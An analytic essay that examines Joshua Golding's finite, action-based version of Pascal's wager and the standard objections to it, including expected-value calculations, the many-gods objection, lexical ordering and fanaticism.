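# Joshua Golding's Version of Pascal's Wager

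## Pascal's wager and the problems Golding set out to solve

Joshua Golding, a philosopher at Bellarmine University, has recast Pascal's wager as a choice about how to live. A person who takes Golding's bet pursues a good relationship with God but need not believe that God exists. Golding treats this relationship as a finite good that is better in kind than any other. He argues that some people can reasonably take the bet even if they think the odds are poor.

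Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, set out the original wager in the *Pensées*, a book he never finished. Philosophers such as Anselm and Aquinas had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal instead argued that people should believe in God because belief is the better bet, given what they stand to win and lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Ian Hacking called the argument the first well-understood contribution to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

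### Expected value and the infinite wager

Decision theorists compare gambles by their expected value: the sum of an option's possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Golding (1999), in *The rational defensibility of being a traditional religious Jew*, explains the idea with two horses. A dollar on horse A has a 1/2 chance of winning a dollar and a 1/2 chance of being lost:

(1/2 × $1) + (1/2 × −$1) = $0

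Horse B has only a 1/3 chance of winning, but a win would bring a profit of $5:

(1/3 × $5) + (2/3 × −$1) = $1

So B is the better bet, although it is the horse more likely to lose.

Golding applies the same arithmetic to a suitor who thinks he has a 1/10 chance of winning the woman he loves if he makes every effort. If he doesn't make the effort, he is certain of some moderate good worth V. If winning her is worth W, the effort has an expected value of W/10, so it is the better option whenever W is more than ten times V. The suitor doesn't need exact figures if he thinks W is far greater than V. But Golding adds that the beliefs and values that go into the calculation must themselves be defensible. If the suitor is deluded about his chances, or has an inflated idea of what marriage to this woman would be worth, he can calculate correctly and still act unreasonably.

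The infinite wager is Pascal's argument in the form that gives the reward for belief infinite value. Golding (2021), in *The Wager Argument*, lays it out as follows:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Believe in God** | infinite gain | some finite loss |
| **Do not believe in God** | finite gain | finite gain |

Suppose that the probability of God's existence is 1/2. Then the expected values are:

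Believing: (1/2 × infinite gain) + (1/2 × finite loss) = infinite gain

Not believing: (1/2 × finite gain) + (1/2 × finite gain) = finite gain

Believing has the higher expected value, and it still would if the probability that God exists were 1/100 or one in a million. Any positive number times infinity is infinity, and subtracting a finite loss makes no difference. The argument fails only if the probability is zero. It also doesn't depend on hell. Golding points out that Pascal does not claim here that unbelievers will suffer great harm if God exists, only that they will miss the infinite gain.

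### How Golding reads Pascal

Pascal starts by claiming that reason cannot settle whether God exists, and he compares the question to a coin toss. Since everyone has to choose, he says, we should look at what each choice puts at stake, and at first sight the believer has everything to gain and nothing to lose. He then imagines a reluctant gambler who replies, "Yes, I must wager; but I may perhaps wager too much." A devout life requires sacrifices, and if there is no God, the believer has made them for nothing. Pascal answers that at even odds it would be foolish not to stake one life to win three, and that the prize here is an eternity of happiness.

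In *Jordan, ed., Gambling on God*, a review of a collection of essays on the wager, Golding (1996) argues that Pascal turns to questions of value only because he thinks that the evidence for and against God is equal and that the choice is forced. Hacking, whose essay is in the collection, takes Pascal to mean that the wager should work at any probability above zero. Golding accepts the arithmetic but thinks Hacking has mistaken its purpose. He thinks Pascal brings in infinite value to answer a gambler who finds the stake too high at fifty-fifty, not someone who thinks God's existence is improbable.

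Pascal's text partly supports Hacking. Pascal also writes of "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes this to extend the argument to any probability that is neither zero nor infinitely small. Golding's reading fits the order of the passage better than it fits that line.

If Golding is right in this dispute, Pascal was addressing only people who find the evidence balanced, and anyone who thinks it counts against God's existence needs another argument. Golding intends his version for such people. In his 1999 paper, he works through the case of a person who gives himself a 1/100 chance of attaining a good relationship with God.

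The other half of Pascal's starting point, the forced choice, looks weaker still. Golding observes in the 2021 chapter that believing a claim to be false is different from not believing it to be true. It seems quite possible, for example, to believe neither that there is life on other planets nor that there is none, and the same may be true of belief in God. A defender of Pascal could reply that agnostics will get no more reward than atheists, so suspending belief amounts to unbelief, but this relies on a theological claim that Pascal has not defended. Golding thinks the reply also misses the point, because agnosticism might still be the most reasonable response to the evidence even if the agnostic misses out on infinite bliss. Pascal allowed practical considerations because he thought the mind has to take a side, so he loses that justification if the mind can stay undecided.

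A choice about how to live is harder to avoid by suspending judgment. An agnostic who never decides whether God exists will still have spent a lifetime either following a religious way of life or not following one.

### What goes wrong with the infinite wager

The best-known complaint, called the involuntarism objection, is that nobody can believe something simply by deciding to. Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, illustrates it by asking whether you could sincerely believe that the sky is green if someone offered you $1,000 to do so.

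Shaffer (2017) explains in *A Thoroughly Modern Wager* that Pascal understood belief is not under direct voluntary control. Pascal advised unbelievers to put themselves in situations where they were likely to acquire belief, by acting and speaking as devout believers do. He expected them sooner or later to develop a sincere faith that no longer depended on the calculation.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the wager requires the impossible. Saka adds that nobody becomes a doctor by a sheer act of will either. People take steps towards it, and the steps may fail. Still, some critics think that Pascal's advice amounts to brainwashing oneself. The advice also assumes that belief earns the reward, and in the 1996 review Golding complains that none of the essays deals adequately with that assumption. He suggests that hope that God exists and a generally positive attitude to the possibility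 may help a person, but he asks why belief should be necessary from the start. He proposes that people seek a good relationship with God by doing whatever would be most likely to bring one about if God exists, which doesn't require them to change their beliefs.

Another difficulty is that the table includes only one God, with one policy on rewards. The many-gods objection is that the wager fails once we consider other possible gods, or ways to gain the same reward without a god. Saka traces it to Denis Diderot, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, who remarked that an imam could reason the same way. If Allah rewards only Muslims and the Christian God rewards only Christians, each religion offers an infinite gain, and Pascal's method gives no reason to choose one over the other.

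The possibilities extend beyond the established religions. In the 2021 chapter, Golding considers a God who rewards only people whose belief did not come from a wager, and another who rewards only atheists. There might be a God who rewards anyone who jumps three times every Tuesday. Or perhaps people can obtain an infinite gain even if no God exists.

In 1996, Golding worried most about a much less exotic rival, a God who forgives everybody. One can dismiss the Tuesday jumpers as a philosopher's invention, but many people who take the traditional God seriously believe he is perfectly good, and some believe he is all-forgiving. Golding expects most of them to concede at least a small probability that some atheists and agnostics will attain infinite bliss. Open-minded unbelievers, the people Pascal wants to persuade, will insist on that probability.

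Small probabilities are a problem for the infinite wager because any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has the same infinite expected value as a larger one. The philosopher Antony Duff argued in 1986 that whatever a person does, there is some small chance of becoming a believer along the way, so every action has infinite expected value. Saka gives the example of brushing one's teeth. Someone who brushes has some chance of heaven, but so does someone who doesn't, so by this reckoning there is no reason to brush.

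Golding gives the cleanest example in the 2021 chapter. One gamble offers a 1/2 chance of an infinite prize, another a 1/20 chance of the same prize. Common sense says to take the first. But:

1/2 × ∞ = ∞ and 1/20 × ∞ = ∞

The calculation ranks them equal. The feature that let Pascal ignore the exact probability of God's existence also makes every other nonzero probability irrelevant.

The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by choosing whatever is most likely to bring the infinite prize. He added that people who actively pursue belief might enjoy an extra benefit in the afterlife that those who come to believe by luck would miss. Golding objected that if expected value gives an absurd answer when both prizes are infinite, there is reason to distrust it when only one is, which is the case Pascal needs. The extra benefits are also finite, and if they count, the finite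 sacrifices of a religious life must count too, which brings back the gambler's worry about staking too much.

Duff's objection also makes the many-gods objection much stronger. If unbelievers have one chance in a million of receiving infinite bliss from a forgiving God, then unbelief has infinite expected value, just as belief does. Arguing that Pascal's God is more probable than the alternatives no longer helps, because any nonzero chance of an infinite good has infinite expected value. Golding's remedy is to make the prize finite. A 1/2 chance of a finite good is worth ten times as much as a 1/20 chance of it, so probabilities matter again. But Pascal relied on infinity to outweigh everything a believer gives up. A finite prize must outweigh those losses in some other way, so Golding needs a good that is better in kind than its competitors.

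### How the proposal developed, from 1990 to 2021

Golding wrote about the nature of faith before he turned to the wager. In *Toward a Pragmatic Conception of Religious Faith*, Golding (1990) defines a religious person as someone who is trying to attain or keep a good relationship with God. Such a person must think there is some chance that God exists but need not believe that God exists. The paper shows that a person who already has this goal acts sensibly in assuming that God exists for the purpose of pursuing it. It does not give an expected-value argument, and in the last sentence Golding leaves for later the question of whether it is rational to pursue the goal at all.

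In 1994 Golding published "Pascal's Wager" in the journal *The Modern Schoolman*. The article is not freely available, so the best evidence of its contents is a few footnotes in the 1999 paper and a remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The encyclopedia describes a detailed analysis of Pascal's reasoning, with more steps than its own analysis has. According to the footnotes, the article discusses the wager critically. They cite it on the complaint that wagering is selfish or impious, on the oddity of settling a religious question by formula, and, from page 136 onwards, on the problem that belief and unbelief can both have infinite expected value.

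The 1994 article probably contained little of the reformulation. When Golding lists the earlier work on which the 1999 paper rests, he names the 1990 paper and a 1993 essay, "On the rationality of being religious". He mentions the 1994 article separately, as a discussion of Pascal. In another footnote he contrasts the value in "the present argument", which is superior in kind but finite, with Pascal's infinite value, and he doesn't say that he had drawn the contrast before. The bibliography of the 2021 chapter omits the article. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the article continues for several pages after its discussion of infinite value, to page 143, and Golding could have sketched a solution there.

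The 1999 paper combines the goal from 1990 with an expected-value argument. Golding applies it to traditional Judaism alone, and the choice is between keeping the Torah and not keeping it. He claims only that this way of life is rationally defensible, meaning that it is reasonable for some people but not required of everyone.

Golding (2003) then expanded the argument into a book, *Rationality and Religious Theism*, in which he argues that it can be rational to be religious even if there is minimal evidence that God exists. He now presents the choice in general terms, as one between following "the religious way" and not following it. Judaism is again his main case, but he ends by asking whether Christians and Muslims could construct a similar argument, or even Taoists and Buddhists, whose religions he classes as non-theistic. Bolos (2006), in a review also titled *Rationality and Religious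 Theism*, reports that Golding calls the approach "neo-Pascalian".

The 2021 chapter mostly surveys the wager and its critics, but at the end Golding describes the repair he finds most promising. It replaces Pascal's infinite reward with a finite good that is superior in kind to every other sort of good, and replaces belief in God with a practical assumption that God exists. Golding acknowledges that anyone who defends this version must still show why it is reasonable to think that a relationship with God is superior in kind to all other goods, and why a religious way of life is more likely than a non-religious one to bring about that relationship.

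## Pursuing a relationship with God without believing that God exists

The practical assumption that takes the place of belief in Golding's wager comes from his 1990 paper. In that paper a religious person is someone who pursues a good relationship with God, and Golding thinks people do this if they meet four conditions:

1. They have some conception of God and of what a good relationship with God would be.
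2. They want to have that relationship.
3. They believe that some actions are more likely than others to bring it about.
4. They act on the desire, at least to some extent, by doing those things.

Golding's definition of a religious person does not require belief that God exists. He also defines God fairly broadly, as a being who is in some way radically supreme, which some people may picture as an impersonal force. The desire for a relationship with God need not be pure, so someone who wants it only to keep up a family tradition still qualifies. He admits that the definition leaves out polytheists and Zen Buddhists, whom many people would call religious.

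To show that the pursuit makes sense without belief, Golding describes a scientist who tries to communicate with extraterrestrial life. She has an idea of what such life would be like, wants to make contact, thinks some methods are more promising than others, and uses the promising ones. She may consider it extremely unlikely that anyone is out there. But she can't think there is no chance at all, because then no method would be better than any other. This is why Golding requires a religious person to see some chance that God exists.

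Many non-religious people would grant that much, so Golding distinguishes the religious person's attitude by a stronger criterion, how the person acts.

### Acting on an assumption

Golding calls this attitude an action-guiding assumption. A person who pursues a goal makes an action-guiding assumption that P if, insofar as they pursue that goal, they try to do whatever is more likely to achieve it if P is true.

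Golding's main example is Dr. Jones, who is trying to cure a patient of a tumor. If the tumor is benign, chemical treatment will help, and surgery is dangerous and unnecessary. If it is malignant, chemicals will do nothing and surgery offers the better chance. If Jones bases his choice on what would work best on a malignant tumor, he is assuming, for the purpose of curing this patient, that the tumor is malignant. He may strongly doubt that it is, and he need not hope that it is.

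People can also believe something or hope for it without acting on it. You can hope to own a million dollars someday and do nothing about it. An action-guiding assumption may also apply to only one of a person's goals. Golding imagines a defense strategist who plans on the assumption that the Russians are cheating on an arms treaty, but who can still try to form warm personal ties with Russian diplomats.

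Golding thinks this differs from "acting as if you believed", which is roughly how the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes the pragmatist view of faith. His reason is that a lack of belief can change what a person ought to do. Suppose Jones, a surgeon, gets too nervous to operate when he believes a patient's life depends on it, so he sends such patients to another surgeon. If he only assumes that a patient's tumor is malignant, he will be calm enough to operate himself.

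In the religious version of the example, two people seek a good relationship with God, but only one believes that God exists. The believer may decide to affirm God's existence aloud every day, while the unbeliever may decide not to, thinking the words are appropriate only from someone who believes them. Pascal advised unbelievers to behave as believers do, but Golding doesn't require unbelievers who seek this relationship to pretend to believe.

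### The Principle of Rational Assumption

According to Golding's Principle of Rational Assumption, if a person pursues a goal and believes they will attain it only if P is true, it is pragmatically rational for them to make an action-guiding assumption that P in pursuing that goal. Golding uses "pragmatically rational" narrowly, to mean that it follows from the person's own beliefs that this course gives them the best chance of attaining the goal.

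He defends the principle in words, but some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to see. Suppose Jones now believes that he can cure his patient only if the tumor is benign, and he puts the chance of that at 1/10. If it is benign, chemicals have an 8/10 chance of working and surgery has a 3/10 chance. His overall chances of a cure are:

Chemicals: (1/10 × 8/10) + (9/10 × 0) = 8/100

Surgery: (1/10 × 3/10) + (9/10 × 0) = 3/100

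The possibility that the tumor is malignant adds nothing to either total, so Jones should do whatever works best on a benign one. This would still be true if the chance of a benign tumor were one in a thousand, since both totals would shrink in proportion.

The principle is too strong as Golding words it, however. Golding himself says that believing something normally implies only being more confident of it than of its opposite. Suppose Jones is 80% sure that the tumor is incurable if it is malignant, but thinks that if a malignant tumor is curable, surgery would work half the time. This adds 9/10 × 2/10 × 1/2 = 9/100 to surgery's chance of success, for a total of 12/100, which makes surgery a better choice than chemicals. Yet Jones still believes that he will succeed only if the tumor is benign. The principle is reliable only when the person is certain, or nearly so, that the goal can't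 be achieved unless P is true, and when the person's choice doesn't affect whether P is true.

Neither restriction matters for "God exists", because nobody can have a real relationship with a God who doesn't exist, and nobody's actions determine whether God exists. So people who pursue a good relationship with God should do whatever is most likely to bring it about if God exists, no matter how likely they think God's existence is.

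How someone pursues a relationship with God without believing that God exists depends on their conception of God. Golding's example is the biblical God, who helps those who seek him, sometimes answers prayers and turns away from people who do evil. Someone with this conception should pray for help and avoid doing evil. They should also interpret events on the assumption that God exists. A person who witnesses a medically inexplicable recovery might conclude that, if God exists, the recovery contains a message for them, and act on that message without ever concluding that God exists.

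None of this justifies the goal itself. Golding gives the example of a man who wants to travel back in time and irrationally believes that a three-day fast will improve his chances. Fasting is pragmatically rational for him by Golding's definition. Golding accepts this result but calls the fast only subjectively rational. It would be objectively rational only if the man's goal and beliefs were rational too.

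The principle has more difficulty when pursuing a goal requires a sacrifice. Imagine a man who wants to be reunited with his brother, who disappeared at sea twenty years ago. He can succeed only if his brother survived, and he thinks the chance of that is one in a thousand. The principle correctly implies that he should search by asking in places where a survivor might have come ashore. But if the search would use up the money he has saved for his daughter's education, the principle gives him no reason to spend it.

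Golding's definition allows for such conflicts. In a footnote, he points out that Jones might decide against putting his patient on a liquid diet for a year because he also wants to spare the patient unnecessary pain. Jones would still be assuming that the tumor is benign. The phrase "insofar as they pursue that goal" keeps such cases from being counterexamples to the definition, but it also means that the principle can't help anyone decide between goals. A religious life takes time and money that could go to other things, so Golding needs a separate argument that the relationship is worth that time and money.

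### What a seeker must still believe

In 1999 Golding described the minimum belief more precisely. The seeker must regard God's existence as a live possibility, which means that they are not totally convinced that God does not exist and are disposed, at least in some circumstances, to take God's existence into account when deciding how to act. Finding the idea of God coherent is not enough, because a scientist could find the idea of extraterrestrial life coherent and still be totally convinced, perhaps from a gut feeling, that there is none.

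Golding proposes that it is reasonable to regard something as a live possibility when one can defend the beliefs that there is at least some small evidence for it and no conclusive proof against it. He thinks God's existence meets this standard for many people, including people who know the critiques that draw on Hume and Freud. Reports of revelation, in Judaism and elsewhere, provide some evidence, and many atheists would concede that they have no definitive proof that God does not exist.

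Many claims that hardly anyone takes seriously would pass Golding's test, because a few sincere reports can count as small evidence and conclusive disproofs are rare. But he uses the test only to establish that a possibility deserves some weight, and how much weight depends on its probability.

Bolos objects that there is surely also some minimal evidence against God's existence. He thinks that anyone deciding whether God exists needs a case that God's existence is more plausible than not, and that Golding's approach leaves more room for doubt than for belief. This is not a good objection to Golding, who is asking people to choose a way of life rather than to conclude that God exists. Evidence against God lowers the chance that a religious life will succeed, but an option with a poor chance can still have the higher expected value, as the bet on horse B did. Bolos also complains, largely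 fairly, that Golding fails to address the question of truth, though a bet can be reasonable even if it loses.

The reply to Bolos depends on how valuable the relationship with God would be. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson explains in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism* that a wager without infinite values works only if one's confidence in the religion is high enough. Michael Rota, who defends a wager of this kind for Christianity, argues that a probability of at least 1/2 is enough. Jackson notes that the threshold can be lower, especially if the finite reward is very large. So Golding doesn't need a probability above 1/2, but only if he can show the relationship is valuable enough to make up for the lower probability.

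### Pursuing the relationship and having it

Golding's assumption makes the wager a choice that people can make. Shaffer argues that the traditional wager isn't a proper decision problem, because a person's options must be things they can do at will, and people can't believe at will. He replaces belief with acceptance, which the philosopher L. J. Cohen described as a voluntary commitment that people make for practical reasons. Golding's assumption is also voluntary, since it consists of trying to do certain things.

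Some of Golding's other requirements are not voluntary, since people can't simply decide to want a relationship with God or to stop being totally convinced that there is no God. Golding can answer that he only claims a religious life is reasonable for some people. This is consistent, but it means his reply to the involuntarism objection works only for people who already meet these requirements.

A more awkward problem is that belief seems to be part of the goal. Golding holds that someone who thinks they already have a good relationship with God is committed to believing that God exists. You can be on Batman's side without believing in Batman, but only because you don't think the relationship is real. In 1999, Golding described the relationship with God as one of mutual recognition and love, which at its height becomes a close bond, or *devekut*, between God and the community. Recognizing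 God includes knowing that God exists, and Golding assumes that people very confidently believe whatever they know.

So an unbeliever can pursue the relationship but can't yet have it in full. Golding accepts this, but he allows that someone who believes only weakly that God exists might be confident that, if God does exist, they have already attained part of the relationship. That part couldn't include knowledge of God. In *The Role of Pascal’s Wager in Authentic Religious Commitment*, Golding (2018) likewise separates the aspects of Jewish religious life for which a pragmatic assumption is enough from those that require full belief.

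This doesn't bring back the whole involuntarism objection. The scientist need not believe in extraterrestrials before she starts looking, and if she makes contact, that will convince her. A seeker could likewise come to believe as a result of finding God.

But seekers can't make this happen, which affects the odds. The 1/100 in Golding's 1999 calculation is the probability of attaining the relationship, which may be much lower than the probability that God exists. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1/10 chance that God exists and, if God exists, a 1/10 chance that a lifetime of religious practice will lead her to know it and to attain the relationship. Her chance of success is then 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100.

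People who seek God and never come to believe also matter to a well-known argument for atheism by the philosopher J. L. Schellenberg. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Hiddenness Argument against God’s Existence*, Schellenberg argues that a perfectly loving God would make a conscious relationship available to everyone capable of it and not resisting. Such a relationship requires belief, so God would ensure that all these people believed. Some of them don't, so Schellenberg concludes that there is no God.

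One common reply to Schellenberg's argument is that a personal relationship with God is possible without belief. Golding can't say this about the full relationship, because on his account it includes knowledge of God. He could say that God may have reasons to make some people wait. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the most common kind of reply. A person who finds the argument conclusive can no longer treat God's existence as a live possibility, and someone who finds it only fairly persuasive should assign God's existence a lower probability.

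### Acceptance, faith and hope

Other defenders of the wager, including Rota, have also shifted its focus from belief to action. According to Apologetics 315's *Book Review* (2018), Rota thinks committing to God roughly means acting in a way that would lead you to God if God were real, which even an atheist can do. This is very close to Golding's action-guiding assumption.

Jackson (2023), in *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager*, asks whether people who wager in this way have faith. She argues that people have faith that God exists if they want it to be true, think it sufficiently likely, are resilient to new evidence against it, and are committed to God. She leaves open exactly how likely they must think it. Someone who puts the probability at 1/100 may fall short, but they can still hope that God exists, because hope requires only wanting something to be true and giving it a probability above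 zero. For example, you can hope that your picnic will stay dry when there is a 95% chance of rain. By this standard, many of Golding's seekers have hope rather than faith, but Golding counts assuming that God exists as part of faith.

Golding asks for less than Jackson does in one respect, since he says that a person who is religious only for the sake of family tradition may even hope that God does not exist. Such a person has neither faith nor hope in Jackson's sense. Jackson has since returned to the subject in "Faith is Weakly Positive" (2025) and in a forthcoming paper, "Anti-Theists Cannot Have Theistic Faith". Their disagreement matters little for the wager, because someone who bets on a relationship with God for its supreme value has good reason to want God to exist.

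Jackson also considers whether commitment without belief is enough to gain the reward. She thinks belief is almost surely not strictly necessary for salvation, because young children who die probably attain it without belief. A hopeful commitment at least improves a person's chances, and it may turn into belief later.

If belief turns out to matter, Jackson has another answer to the involuntarism objection. She thinks people have more control over their beliefs when the evidence is ambiguous enough for a reasonable person to go either way. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen recalled a period during his conversion when he could switch at will between seeing the world as created and as uncreated. Such control could help a seeker torn between belief and unbelief. It is unlikely to help someone who thinks God's existence is very improbable, and Golding wants his argument to work for that person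 too.

### The charge of self-interest

Another complaint, which applies to action as much as to belief, is that seeking God for personal gain seems ignoble or even impious. As Jackson recounts, the American philosopher William James suggested in 1896 that if we were God, we would probably enjoy denying such calculating believers their reward.

Golding replies that the relationship has objective as well as subjective value, since it would bring joy and also make a person flourish as a human being. He adds that in the Jewish sources the relationship is communal and part of a larger project of bringing all humanity into a good relationship with God. Someone who takes the bet may therefore be thinking of their community and the world.

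The appeal to objective value is weak, because people who pursue their own flourishing are still pursuing their own good. The communal point is better, but Golding shows only that the bettor *may* care about others. A selfish person who valued the relationship highly enough could do the same calculation and get the same answer. Jackson similarly aims only to show that people can wager from good motives. She cites Rota's suggestion that one might do it for the sake of family and friends.

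In the 2021 chapter, Golding defends Pascal more bluntly. He argues that pursuing your own interest is wrong only if you do something immoral along the way, and that the Bible often urges people to believe and worship because it is good for them. Golding's 1999 account of the relationship suggests a further reply. He distinguishes loving God for what God provides from a higher love of God for what God is, and the good relationship includes both. Someone who cared only about the rewards could start to pursue it but could not fully attain it until they also loved God for God's own sake.

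## A finite good better in kind than any other

Whatever the seeker's motives, the bet is worth making only if the relationship is valuable enough to make up for a poor chance of attaining it. Golding argues that the relationship is better in kind than anything else a person could have, without putting a number on its value. His argument starts from the nature of God.

In 1999, Golding set out a Jewish conception of God as the Supreme Person. "Person" means a being that can think and act freely. "Supreme" means better in kind than every other possible being, so that the combined goodness of everything else would not come close to God's. Golding connects this supremacy with the traditional beliefs that God is uncreated, independent and eternal. He also extends it to God's character, so that God's benevolence is higher in kind than human benevolence.

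He then argues that the relationship is superior in the same way, because people who bond with God share in God's own personality. No quantity of other goods would add up to the value of that relationship.

### From the worth of a person to the worth of a relationship

Golding supports this step with an analogy. Suppose Jacob and Rachel love and respect each other, and Rachel is wise, brilliant, generous, honest and brave. Jacob has bonded with her as a person, so in some sense he takes part in her personality. Golding finds it plausible that the worth of such a relationship depends on the worth of the persons in it. If so, a relationship with a supreme person would be supremely worthwhile.

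Golding concedes that this won't compel everyone. Some readers may value other things above relationships of any kind, and others may doubt that a relationship gets its worth from the people in it. Some philosophers think that nobody can defend or criticize a value judgment by reason. If they are right, he says, a religious Jew's values are neither more nor less rational than anyone else's. He disagrees with them but leaves that debate aside. He claims only that if the Jewish conceptions of God and of the relationship are coherent, a person can reasonably regard the relationship as supremely valuable.

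The analogy supports part of the argument, since most people would rather be close to someone admirable than to someone cruel. But the worth of a relationship also depends on how close it is. Jacob gains little from Rachel's wisdom if they exchange only a few polite words a year. A human being might share in God's goodness only slightly, and it isn't obvious that a slight share in a supreme good is itself supreme.

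A bigger gap is that Rachel is better than other people only by degree. Jacob may value her above his career, but he could sensibly leave her if staying meant losing his health, his home and all his friends. So the analogy suggests that better people make for better relationships, but it doesn't show that any relationship could outweigh every quantity of other goods. That part of the argument depends entirely on the idea that God is better in kind than everything else.

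In *Becoming Perfect and Other Axiological Advantages of Theism*, Miksa (2026) argues against the view that a godless universe with souls and karma could offer people everything that a universe with God could. Miksa thinks that some forms of theism offer unique goods, including an intimate mutual relationship with Perfection. This would help Golding only partly, because a good can be unique without being better than all others. Friendship with a particular neighbor is one example.

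### The 1999 calculation

Golding calls the value of a good relationship with God G. He imagines someone who doubts that God exists or that God gave the Torah, and who thinks that keeping the Torah offers a 1/100 chance of G. If it fails, Golding assumes that the religious life will have been worth nothing at all. Not keeping the Torah brings a certain lesser good, V, which may be very large. It also offers a 1/200 chance of G, because some other religious way of life might lead there. The expected values are:

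Keeping the Torah: (1/100 × G) + (99/100 × 0) = G/100

Not keeping the Torah: (1 × V) + (1/200 × G) = V + G/200

Keeping the Torah is the better option if G/100 is greater than V + G/200. Subtracting G/200 from both sides leaves G/200 > V, so G must be more than 200 times V.

The same steps work for any probabilities. If p is the chance of G with a religious life and q is the chance without one, the religious life has the higher expected value when:

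(p − q) × G > V

So the decision depends on how much a religious life raises a person's chance of G, whatever the reason for the increase. Someone who thinks they have a 9/10 chance of G whether or not they live religiously has no reason to give up V, but someone with much worse odds may have a good reason to.

Golding's assumptions are unfavorable to religion. Many people who keep the Torah would say they value the community and the Sabbath whether or not they attain a relationship with God. If these benefits are worth U, the extra chance of G only has to make up for V − U.

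A finite G also restores the ranking that the infinite wager lost, with a 1/2 chance of the prize worth more than a 1/20 chance. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sharpened Duff's objection that every action has infinite expected value by imagining a person who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. With an infinite reward, the coin toss is as good as wagering outright. In Golding's example, someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to keep the Torah would have a 3/400 chance of G and a 1/2 chance of V:

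(3/400 × G) + (1/2 × V)

This is halfway between the value of keeping the Torah and the value of not keeping it, so tossing the coin can never beat the better of the two.

### What "finite" can mean

At the end of the calculation, Golding says that G is superior in kind to V, so it must be worth more than 200V, and indeed more than V multiplied by any number. He concludes that the exact probabilities don't matter, as long as the person thinks keeping the Torah is the most likely way to attain G.

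But no finite number can do this. If V is 1 and G is a billion, then two billion times V is more than G. Golding also cannot say that G and V belong on different scales, because his calculation adds them together.

Another repair, from the 2021 chapter, has the same limit. Golding suggests treating an infinite prize as at least as good as some enormous finite one. Suppose one gamble offers a 1/20 chance of an infinite prize and another offers a 1/2 chance of a large finite prize. The first would be the better gamble even if its prize were finite, provided it was more than ten times as large as the other, and an infinite prize is surely at least as good as that. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the substitute depends on the odds. If the chance were 1/2,000 instead of 1/20, the substitute would have to be more than a thousand times as large as the other prize. Any particular finite substitute,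 unlike an infinite prize, will be too small once the odds are long enough.

Golding must therefore either rank G separately from ordinary goods or put it on the same scale and give up the claim that it exceeds every multiple of V.

### Ranking the higher good first

A lexical ordering ranks options by the higher good first and uses lesser goods only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Hájek builds a wager of this type by separating "earthly" from "heavenly" value and giving salvation one unit of heavenly value. People choose the option with the most heavenly value on average and consider earthly value only if two options tie.

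By this method, keeping the Torah offers 1/100 of a unit of the higher good and not keeping it offers 1/200, so keeping it is better, however large V is. The same holds for one chance in a trillion against one in two trillion. This fits Golding's claim that the exact probabilities don't matter. It makes sense of the word "finite" too, because a one-half chance of G is worth half a unit, yet no amount of V can match it. The method also fits the definition in his 2021 chapter, where any small amount of a qualitatively superior good is better than any amount of a lesser kind. Golding accepts there that even a slight chance of the superior good is better than a large chance of any amount of the lesser one.

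A lexical ordering departs from standard decision theory. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that the classic versions of the theory include a rule called continuity. Suppose a gamble offers some chance of a great prize and nothing if you lose. Under continuity, as the chance of winning falls toward zero, it must reach a point where the gamble is exactly as good to you as a dollar in your hand. Hájek and Jackson use the rule to show what is odd about infinite rewards, but a lexical ordering breaks it too. If the prize is G, the gamble is better than the dollar at every chance above zero and becomes worse only at zero. The supposedly finite G therefore behaves like an infinite good in any comparison with ordinary goods.

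It also leads to fanaticism, the preference for a chance of an enormous good, however tiny, over the certainty of a large one. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom adapted from a story by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Hájek and Jackson's retelling, a mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger is telling the truth. The promise therefore has an expected value of 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

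Bostrom's Pascal could keep his wallet if he trusted the mugger a thousand times less. Someone who uses a lexical ordering doesn't have that defense. If the mugger offers to improve their standing with God, they must pay as long as they think paying improves their chances at all.

Fanaticism has serious defenders, because the alternatives are also unattractive. People who instead treat very small probabilities as zero will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money, according to an argument by the philosopher Petra Kosonen that Hájek and Jackson report. Some long shots also seem worth taking. Hájek and Jackson describe a warlord with a medicine that could save millions of lives. She will release it if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing over the wallet seems reasonable, even though snow there is extremely unlikely.

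But these defenses don't justify a lexical ordering. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, whose defense Hájek and Jackson cite, argues that for any probability, however small, some finite good is large enough to be worth the gamble. The good can get larger as the probability shrinks. On a lexical ordering, the same good is worth the gamble at every probability, which is a much stronger claim.

Golding says that a "very" religious Jew subordinates all other goals to the relationship with God, but that a person can be a traditional religious Jew without being very religious. People count as religious to the extent that they pursue the relationship. But it is hard to see how anyone who ranked G lexically above everything else could justify less than complete devotion. If another hour of prayer improved their chances of attaining G at all, they would have to choose it over an hour of music. Their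 enjoyment of the music would count only if the chances were exactly equal.

Golding could reply that people who never rest will give up, or that the Torah allows for family life and pleasure. These replies would permit a fairly normal life, but they would make every ordinary pleasure a means to something else. He could also point out, correctly, that half-hearted practice is better than none, but a person's reasons for starting to practice are also reasons to do more.

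### Putting the relationship on an ordinary scale

Suppose instead that G is a very large number on the same scale as V, say 1,000V. Now the probabilities matter:

| Chance of G with a religious life | Chance of G without one | Value of a religious life | Value of a non-religious life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1/200 | 10V | 6V |
| 1/10,000 | 1/20,000 | 0.1V | 1.05V |

A religious life doubles the person's chance of G in both rows. It is clearly the better bet in the first row and clearly the worse one in the second, where G would have to be worth more than 20,000V for it to be the better bet. So Golding would have to give up his claim that the exact probabilities don't matter.

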